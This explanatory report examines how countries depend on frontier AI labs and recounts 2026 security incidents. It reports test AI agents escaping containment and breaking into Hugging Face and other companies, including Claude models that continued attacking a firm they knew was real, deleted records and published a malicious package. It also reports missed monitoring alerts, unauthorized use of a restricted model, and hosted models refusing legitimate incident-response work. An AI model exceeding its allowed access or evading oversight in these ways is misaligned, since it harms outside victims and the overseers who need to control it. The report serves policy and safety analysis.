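# Security Incidents at Frontier AI Labs and National Dependence on AI Providers

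## How countries depend on AI providers, and how a lab's security failure can reach them

In July 2026, AI models that the American company OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, concluded that Europe must become self-sufficient in AI faster, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026). He argued that Europe has little insight into what foreign providers' systems can do and could lose access to them at short notice.

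Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models. Ministries, banks and hospitals in most of the world don't train such models and instead rent access to them over the internet. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power that frontier AI needs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. Whether a security failure at a lab gives other governments a reason to change this arrangement depends on which of several kinds of dependence they mean and which of several harms they fear.

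### The layers of AI supply

AI reaches its users through several layers of industry, and chips are the bottom layer. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, reports that Nvidia, an American firm, had over 90 per cent of the market for specialised AI processors in about 2024. Nvidia designs its processors but relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make them, and TSMC needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

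The chips go into data centres, and most customers rent time on them from a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had nearly three-quarters of that market. The models run on the rented machines, and applications such as chatbots, coding assistants and bank fraud detectors run on the models. Gambacorta and Shreeti count training data as another layer between the cloud and the models. They found that more than 300 models were on the market, but that only a handful of firms were behind the leading ones.

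Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, found that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon are active in most or all layers of the AI supply chain, while OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models but have little presence in chips and cloud computing. A ministry that rents a model from Anthropic is therefore also an indirect customer of a cloud company and a chipmaker, even if it has no contract with either.

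A country can control one layer of the AI stack and still depend on foreign companies for another. SK Telecom's consortium in South Korea trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch with government money, partly to reduce the country's reliance on foreign models, but it used more than a thousand Nvidia processors to do so. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, a $3.54 billion project with "sovereign" in its name, also uses Nvidia chips, and Oracle, another American company, operates it. The CNAS index includes both projects and concludes that a national data centre moves a country's exposure to American technology from one layer to another. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal control from operational control. A state may own a data centre and have jurisdiction over everything inside it, yet be unable to observe or change what the machines are doing. A weakness low in the stack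 also limits the state's control higher up.

Some of these dependencies can cause disruption sooner than others. If Nvidia stopped selling to a country, the processors already in its data centres would keep working, and the shortage would begin to matter when the country next needed to buy more. A country can lose access to a model hosted on someone else's servers within the same day.

That is why it matters how a country gets its models. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run it. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Customers send questions or documents over the internet and get answers back, so the provider handles their material. The provider also decides when to change the model and can stop serving it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines.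 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the developer cannot recall the weights after release. Users can also more easily remove the model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with dangerous requests.

In practice, the distinction between hosted and open-weight models is less clear. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which it recommends running on 64 or more linked AI processors. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the weights are of little use as a fallback to a state without the machines to run them. Users who lack the machines will reach such a model through a cloud company, so for them it is again a hosted model, except that several companies can host the same model.

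### When use becomes dependence

A country depends on an AI supplier if it could not replace that supplier quickly at acceptable cost. The degree of dependence varies with how many suppliers can do the task, how long a switch would take, and what would stop in the meantime. Heavy use is a poor guide to dependence. A ministry may use a chatbot to tidy up a million letters a month and hardly depend on it, because a dozen other chatbots could do the same work and pensions would still be paid during a switch.

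The number of suppliers a country can choose from depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that much everyday security work, such as sorting through logs, does not need a frontier model, so the choice there is wide. For the hardest hacking tasks, the choice was narrow in July 2026. British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack 41 known flaws in a piece of browser software, and it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20 of the flaws.

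The number of suppliers a firm has also depends on whether one counts cloud platforms or model developers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before letting any foreigner use its two strongest models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Firms that had bought the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers. A firm with contracts at two clouds therefore still depended on a single supplier, Anthropic, for these models.

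Switching AI providers takes time, and *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) describes the work it can involve. Programmers may have to rewrite applications for a different interface and replace the services that check users' identities and monitor the system. The customer also has to move large datasets, redo any fine-tuning (extra training that fits a model to the customer's own material), and train staff on the new system. Tran notes that a state can keep full legal authority over a public service and still have no practical way to change its provider without disrupting the service. The June order took effect within days, faster than any public purchasing procedure could arrange a replacement.

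While a model is unavailable, the disruption depends on how heavily the work relies on it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the Anthropic models into their production systems stopped mid-task. Someone who used the same models to polish emails presumably switched to another tool. Financial supervisors in the European Union already apply similar reasoning to companies that supply banks and insurers with information technology. CNMV (2025), the Spanish securities regulator, describes a procedure for assessing a provider's importance to the whole system, the critical functions it supports and how easily its customers could switch to another.

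### Several suppliers, or a supplier of one's own

Wildberger mentioned relying less on foreign providers and self-sufficiency close together, but these are separate policies. Diversification means having several providers, at home or abroad, that can do the same work, while self-sufficiency means being able to meet national needs with AI that the country builds, runs and controls.

A country with contracts at three American labs has diversified its providers but is not self-sufficient. If intruders cripple one lab, the country can move its work to the other two, but an order from Washington could cut off its access to all three. If a country's ministries all use a single domestic provider instead, no foreign government can switch the model off by withdrawing a licence, but one break-in at that provider could stop work at every ministry at once.

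Much of the writing on "sovereign AI" falls between the two. Bernhard Rohleder, who heads the German digital industry association Bitkom, says in Kaufmann's *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (2026) that a digitally sovereign country has substantial capabilities of its own in key technologies and can freely choose where to buy the rest. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions, and explicitly not as literal autarky. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) is closer still to diversification, defining digital sovereignty as a practical ability to change suppliers, audit systems, protect data and keep essential services running through a disruption. Wildberger wants more than any of these: European systems that can compete at the frontier.

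Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without a frontier lab use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback, ideally on domestic machines. The state would still rely on a model built by somebody else, but nobody else could turn it off. Keeping the fallback ready also costs money. Frost and colleagues see the same tension, since resilience can mean paying the fixed costs of AI infrastructure more than once.

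### Five ways a failure at a lab can do harm

A lab's security can fail, for example, because spies get in, an employee takes material out or, as in July 2026, the lab's own models escape. For an outside country, the consequences matter more than the cause, and they fall into five groups.

- Data exposure: an outsider gets hold of material that customers entrusted to the lab. A spy might copy the draft budget that a finance ministry had uploaded for a summary. This falls on the lab's customers and on the people whose details those customers keep.
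- Tampering: someone alters a model, or the software around it, so that it misbehaves. A coding model might start to leave a hidden weakness in the programs it writes. Customers are the ones who suffer, at least to begin with.
- Model theft: someone copies the weights. A criminal gang with a stolen model that is good at hacking could turn it on anybody, so everyone is exposed.
- Harm to outsiders: the lab's models or systems damage third parties, as they did at Hugging Face. Everyone is exposed to this as well.
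- Loss of service: customers can no longer use the model, as happened to Anthropic's in June 2026. Only customers lose it, along with whoever relies on their work.

The theft of a model can cause harm far beyond the lab because a stolen model resembles an open-weight one. Nobody can recall it, and the thief can remove its safeguards. The lab also cannot watch for misuse or close an account, as it can with a model it hosts. Unlike an open-weight model, a stolen one may never be published. An intelligence service would more likely keep it to itself, which would endanger whomever the service chose to attack.

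Harm to outsiders is the least familiar of the five, and it is the one that set off the German debate. According to OpenAI's first statement (2026), its models were looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill and correctly inferred that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), states that the events did not affect its customers' data or the working and availability of its products. The damage fell on Hugging Face, which the models attacked for what it had in storage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security* that OpenAI's models also broke into four Australian government agencies.

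A security failure at a lab can also harm people who are not its customers. If a tampered model inserts a weakness into a program, the weakness reaches everyone who buys that program, including people who may never have heard of the lab.

Loss of service has several causes. A lab may have an ordinary outage, or may shut down its systems while it removes an intruder. A government or the provider may also withdraw access, which is called a cut-off, as happened in June. Reports cited by Woodward and Rogoyski trace the American order behind the June cut-off to a security problem, the discovery of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

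### A tax authority with one hosted model

The tax authority of a mid-sized European country might send every return, with the scanned receipts and letters attached, to a single model hosted by an American lab. The model would extract the figures and mark doubtful returns for a human inspector.

The tax authority could switch to another model, since several labs sell models that can read a scanned form, and some open-weight models can too. But switching would take roughly four months. Its programmers have spent a year adjusting the system to the country's forms, and they would need to rewrite the connections and check the new model's error rates before anyone trusted it with a refund. Inspectors could read returns by hand in late autumn, when few come in, but losing the model in the weeks after the filing deadline would stop refunds for millions of people.

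If intruders reached the lab's records of what customers have sent, they would have the incomes, addresses and bank details of much of the population, and changing suppliers afterwards would not get the data back. Someone could also alter the model so that tax returns containing a certain phrase never go to an inspector. The tax authority cannot examine the model's weights, so it might find out only by having people re-read a sample of the returns that passed. If the lab went offline, or a government ordered it to stop serving foreigners, tax refunds would be delayed.

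The remaining two harms could reach a tax authority even if it had never bought anything from the lab and its staff still did all the reading themselves. Thieves with a copy of the model could use it to forge thousands of convincing refund claims. A model under test at the lab might also break into the authority's servers to look for something it could use, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

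The tax authority's director could sign up a second lab. If the first lab's service were cut off, refunds would resume sooner, provided the second lab could still serve foreign customers and its connection was ready. But if both labs read live returns, the country's tax records would sit on two companies' servers instead of one. Alternatively, the director could run an open-weight model in the authority's own data centre. The returns could then stay in the building and no lab could withdraw the model, but the authority would be responsible for keeping intruders away from it.

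## What happened in the 2026 incidents, and who was harmed

Some, but not all, of the harms that the tax authority's director has to plan for happened in 2026. Between April and October, five security failures at frontier labs became public, counting a run of similar test accidents at several labs as one. They range from AI models that spent days inside another company's systems to an accusation that someone hid a recorder in a meeting room.

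### April: outsiders use Anthropic's restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available, because it considered the model good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to enable dangerous attacks. It gave access to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, several other big companies and about 40 more organisations so that they could test and secure their own systems. A handful of people in a private online forum also gained access, without authorisation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which first reported this on 21 April, dates their access to the day of the announcement.

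The group gained access through a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, where one member worked, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group also used details from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

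Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who backed up the account with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but it is harder to establish how they had been using it. The same person said that the members used the model regularly but not for hacking tasks, reportedly to avoid attracting attention, and that they could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) that the group still had access when Bloomberg published.

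Of the five harms, this comes closest to model theft, but it was much milder. The outsiders could query Mythos, but nobody has reported that they copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. No victim has come forward, in large part because of the group's own choices. The same access would have let a criminal gang use a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to sell.

David Lindner, head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get into the model, China already had access. He offered no evidence for this. He also argued, more usefully, that a leak was close to inevitable because some 40 companies were on the list and thousands of people could probably open the model.

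### July: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

The July break-in did far more damage, and both companies involved have published detailed accounts of it. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which requires a model to find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test without the safeguards used in its products so that it could see what the models were capable of. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, carried out some of it.

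The agents (copies of the models, each working through its own task) got unauthorised access to the internet on 8 July. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, dated 9 to 13 July, according to its timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents first used another company's platform to prepare the attack, and OpenAI says they compromised Hugging Face's own production systems from 11 to 13 July. Most of the actions failed, as Forlini reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), so the total reflects the agents' persistence more than the damage they did.

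Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. The company disclosed it publicly on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reports more than 17,000 logged events. At that point, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was.

OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July an alert went off inside OpenAI, and investigators began to trace what the agents had been doing. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.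 On 21 July, twelve days after the first recorded action, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

OpenAI wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for six days and Hugging Face had published its own findings. OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity then brought down an internal service on 4 July. After finding that the agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, responders made repairs and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these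 signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Hugging Face lost control of part of its production systems for about two days. The agents ran code on 41 production machines, took credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform, and copied some internal data and four private code repositories. The only customer material they read was five datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking test or a related one, and some technical records of searches. OpenAI adds that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

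The harm could have been much worse, because an intruder who altered the files that developers download from Hugging Face could have reached many other organisations. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and its checks of its software packages found no problems. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and call in forensic specialists. It analysed the attack with an open-weight model after hosted models had refused much of the work. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which made a little work for people who had nothing to do with the test.

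Other outsiders suffered less serious intrusions. The agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base for the main attack. Hugging Face later corrected its account to say that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure. OpenAI's review found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four publicly available services. They used two of the accounts in the operation and only read the contents of the other two. Constantin reports that OpenAI's models have also entered the systems of Australian public agencies.

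OpenAI says its customers' data and service were unaffected, but the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Between 13 and 19 July they worked their way to full administrator access on one of its research clusters. This was the closest any 2026 incident came to the conditions for tampering, because someone with that control over the right machines could in principle interfere with a model or the software around it. OpenAI has reported no such interference, and the cluster ran test environments, not customer services.

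The evidence for this reassurance comes from OpenAI and from CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI brought in to validate its main findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out a separate investigation with a narrow scope (beSpacific, 2026, reproduces its terms). Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on how the models behaved between 7 and 13 July. They said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had not redacted anything important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. It therefore supports OpenAI's account of the models' behaviour much more than its account of what happened to customers.

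According to OpenAI, the agents gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the answer the test required, but they wrongly treated a proper solution as required too and tried to find one at Hugging Face.

Schneier, a security writer, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under American computer crime law. A reader of his blog pointed out that prosecutors would find it hard to prove that OpenAI intended the intrusion. Schneier also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. The comparison is speculative, but governments may treat identical damage very differently depending on where the lab is.

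### Claude, Meta and Google models enter real companies' systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made public on 30 July. A fourth was found in August, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to the assessment it published in September.

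All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude reached the internet through that connection, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage that Anthropic had identified by July. The fictional company in its exercise had the same name as a real one, and the model attacked the real one in four runs. In each run, it recognised that the company was real but continued. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment says the model downloaded user data in bulk and also deleted records. The July account had not mentioned the deletions.

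Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into one of its databases. The model had never set out to attack this company and did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

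In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The fourth incident, which the first search missed, was the oldest. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. By September, Anthropic had investigated this incident less thoroughly than the others but did not consider it more severe.

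The victims were again outsiders. Anthropic ran the exercises on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so its customers were at no greater risk than anyone else. A company could become a victim because of its name, and buying AI from another provider would not have protected it.

None of the known victims raised the alarm. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January. This makes it hard to say how common such incidents are, because the number on record depends on which labs have searched their old tests and how well. Anthropic's first search covered more than a hundred thousand runs and missed one incident.

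In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test arrangements and accepted that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it revised this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs, and that Claude had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the internet was real. The difference matters to potential future victims because sealing the test environment would fix the faulty arrangements but not the model's recklessness. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, though Anthropic cautions that its simulation may be a poor guide to the real world.

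Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes it as a test by the institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

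Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems. CNN reported Meta's incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and the Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, four large American developers have now had models break into outside systems during tests.

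### October: Cathedral gets into Anthropic's business systems

In October, people at the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to search for weaknesses at Anthropic under a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to find and report flaws. The agents got into internal systems through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other firms. Cathedral's founders worked at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and the startup sells AI security tools to the American government and to companies. It described the findings in a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed.

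Cathedral says this took less than 12 hours. Anthropic replied that the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* concludes that the 12 hours cover only the phase of the search that succeeded. Both accounts can be true, because the software the researchers did break into came from Anthropic's suppliers.

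The two sides agree on much of what the researchers reached. The draft report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offer details and internal chat messages about advanced models. Anthropic says the researchers reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but not customers' messages to Claude, Claude's answers, or Anthropic's AI source code or model weights. It acknowledges that the systems held basic user account records and business contact details for some customers and partners, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an account of the dispute on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

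That makes it a small data exposure. For a ministry that uses Claude, the exposed data might include the name and work address of the official who signed the contract, but it would not include the documents the ministry had asked Claude to read. A spy could use contact details to write a convincing email, but there is no evidence that anyone has done so. Anthropic told reporters it had found no sign that anyone other than Cathedral had exploited the flaws.

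There is some dispute over who discovered the intrusion. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) includes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. That wording leaves open how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic also disabled the software until the suppliers had confirmed repairs, and informed federal officials.

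Cathedral and Anthropic disagree more sharply about what the episode means. Cathedral argues that ordinary weaknesses in office software can endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should treat the findings as a warning. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it followed good research practice and kept its access to data minimal.

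Neither company is disinterested, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic sells a service that depends on customers' trust. The Washington Post so asked Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, to read the report. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He called the risk from connecting outside software to company systems huge for everybody, but also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His judgement fits the Mythos case in April, when outsiders also got in through another company. It gives less support to the larger claim about national security, since Cathedral did not reach the model weights or customers' conversations.

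### October: an arrest at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives use. TechSpot reported the arrest in *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026), along with OpenAI's statement that it had seen no sign of anyone accessing model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November.

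Since the engineer denies the charge, it is not yet clear whether a security failure took place. If the accusation is true, OpenAI would be the immediate victim, having lost the confidentiality of whatever its executives said in the room, which could range from personnel matters to plans for protecting a new model. There is no report of harm to customers or outsiders, and the case does not fit any of the five harms. It is relevant to them only as a possible first step, because someone who knew how a lab guards its weights or its customers' files would be better placed to steal them later.

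### The incidents and the five harms

Most of the record comes from the companies. The evidence is strongest for the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI, which owned the attacker, and Hugging Face each published an account, and the two largely agree. By the end of July, however, OpenAI had released only a seven-point update, while Hugging Face had published a 23-page report. OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August. For the four Claude incidents, nearly everything outsiders know comes from Anthropic, which withheld most of the transcripts to protect the victims. The public learned of the Mythos incident from an informant and of the Cathedral incident from the intruder's rival account, so in both cases the lab was responding to someone else's account.

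In the table, "none reported" means that no company, investigator or journalist has described such a harm, though it may still have occurred. The column for loss of service covers the labs' customers and is empty for all five incidents. The interruption that customers experienced in 2026, the June suspension of two Anthropic models, followed a government order.

| Incident | Data exposure | Tampering | Model theft | Harm to outsiders | Loss of service | Where the record comes from |
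|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | None reported | None reported | Partial: outsiders used the model, with no report of copied weights | None reported | None reported | One unnamed informant with documents; a short statement from Anthropic |
| Hugging Face, July | None at OpenAI, by its own account | None found in Hugging Face's public files; none reported at OpenAI | None reported | Yes: Hugging Face, a Modal customer and accounts on other services | None at OpenAI, by its own account | Mostly OpenAI and Hugging Face; a limited outside review |
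| Claude, Meta and Google tests, made public July to September | None reported among the labs' customers | None reported in the labs' products | None reported | Yes: several organisations, with stolen data and deleted records in the worst Claude case | None reported | Almost entirely Anthropic for its four cases; press reports and company confirmation for Meta and Google |
| Cathedral, October | Limited: some customers' contact details and account records | None reported | None, according to Anthropic | None reported | None reported | The intruder's draft report and Anthropic's reply, both through the press; one outside expert |
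| OpenAI engineer, October | None reported | None reported | No sign, according to OpenAI | None reported | None reported | A criminal accusation that the engineer denies; a statement from OpenAI |

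## The case for diversifying after a breach

Nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Reuters that the episode was "very alarming". He called for stronger safeguards for AI systems and faster progress towards European self-sufficiency. The break-in clearly supports the call for safeguards, but its connection with self-sufficiency is looser and depends on several separate claims.

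### Wildberger's argument

In the interview of 30 July, which Asharq Al-Awsat carried, Wildberger gave three reasons that bear on security:

- People may not be able to control such systems. Wildberger called it the crucial question how far they can keep control and really manage them.
- Foreign buyers see little of what the models can do.
- Europe could lose access to the models at short notice.

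He concluded that Europe should build more data centres and its own AI systems that can compete at the frontier. He also gave an economic reason that doesn't depend on security failures at AI labs. He thinks Europe can keep up with global competition only if it is self-sufficient. He used part of the interview to appeal to investors, saying that energy costs more in Germany than in some other markets but "good money can still be made".

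The break-in is good evidence for the worry about control. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible a week after they had left Hugging Face's systems. Forlini writes that if the company was unaware of what they were doing, this casts doubt on its ability to monitor them. She also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said models are now capable in so many ways that one can lose track of any single ability. He comes close to conceding Wildberger's point. But the break-in is mainly a reason for better containment and monitoring wherever such models are trained. It would be a reason to train them in Europe if a European lab could control them better, and Wildberger gave no argument for that.

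Foreigners were complaining about too little access before the break-in. In the spring, Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos excluded EU institutions, although some British financial institutions had access. The Next Web reports that European Commission officials had four or five meetings with Anthropic, made little progress, and flew to San Francisco to press their case. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came too late. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its own new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

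ENISA has since gained access to Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency would receive the model. Testing began only in September, three months after Anthropic had granted access and without the latest version, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra faster, within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

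The break-in exposed a gap in this kind of access. One of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so an agency that tested only OpenAI's products would not have come across it. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the EU's AI Office demanded details of the test incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Europe has been using negotiation and legal powers to learn more about American models. Having a European model, however good, would not help ENISA find out what OpenAI is testing in California.

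The fear of losing access is based on the June suspension of the two Anthropic models, since the break-in did not interrupt anyone's use of OpenAI's models. Other politicians had voiced this fear before the break-in. Fortune (2026) quotes Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, who said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

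Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, distinguished between the two events more carefully than Wildberger did. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* (informationmatters, 2026) reports that he said the break-in carried "material national security risks", but that his reason for wanting Britain to build its own capabilities, and so gain leverage, was the American export controls on Mythos.

The Economist, in a July editorial summarised by informationmatters, roughly accepted Wildberger's concerns about control, visibility and access but rejected his remedy. It took the danger of a cut-off seriously but argued that a state-backed attempt to match the leading American labs "would be doomed", because OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. It advised countries to invest in data centres and make sure they could turn to open-weight models if they lost access. A commentary from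 the Brussels university VUB goes further and calls a European model at the top level "simply impossible", partly because the best models help to build their successors and partly because chips are scarce.

"Impossible" is probably too strong. Chinese labs also have trouble getting chips, and in June one of them released a model that Business Insider rated equal to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from a few months earlier. But China has far more computing power than Europe. Official policy has also moved away from Wildberger's conclusion. *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) discusses the partnership with Nvidia that his own government announced in October to bring more of the company's chips to Germany. *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was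 putting industrial applications ahead of top-end models of its own.

### The refused forensic work

Hugging Face's clean-up gives a more practical reason for having an alternative. Its staff had to make sense of a long and unusually confusing log. Rob T. Lee writes for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that it was full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The staff wanted AI models to read the whole log, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

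They first submitted the real attack commands and malicious code to hosted frontier models, which needed to read them to analyse the attack. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face explained, they could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which it said "refused a large part of that work". Fable's refusals were at least partly by design. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company released Fable 5 widely with safeguards that block "dual-use" hacking work, which can help attackers as well as defenders.

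The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, the model that Business Insider had rated highly. The Beijing company Z.ai had released its weights in mid-June. Hugging Face ran the model on its own infrastructure, which kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's boss, Clem Delangue, said open models let the company do the work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The company's written advice was narrower, telling defenders to have a capable model they can run themselves and to vet it before an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose community of security chiefs wrote a post-mortem of the attack, recommends that organisations check within a month whether their models, including an open-weight fallback,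 can analyse malicious code during a live response.

That advice follows from what happened, but it rests on one team's experience with one kind of work. A tax authority could use a hosted model to read scanned returns for years without running into this kind of refusal, though its security staff might run into one on the day of a breach.

### Why the model's nationality did not matter

Hugging Face needed a model that was capable enough, would read attack code and could run on Hugging Face's own machines. GLM-5.2 met these requirements, but it came from China, which most advocates of European self-sufficiency don't want to depend on either. A French or German model with the same three properties would have worked just as well. A European lab that hosted its model behind safeguards like Anthropic's would presumably have refused the work.

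Dependence on American chips also remains. Nvidia offers its own compressed version of GLM-5.2, and the model's Hugging Face page lists two Nvidia processors as the test hardware. Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, where many people find such models, according to Euronews' *NVIDIA kauft Hugging Face* (2026).

A model's country of origin could matter more over time. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models replaces one dependency with another. This seems right about future versions, which a Chinese company could decide not to publish, but less so about a model already on a country's own disks, because nobody else can switch it off.

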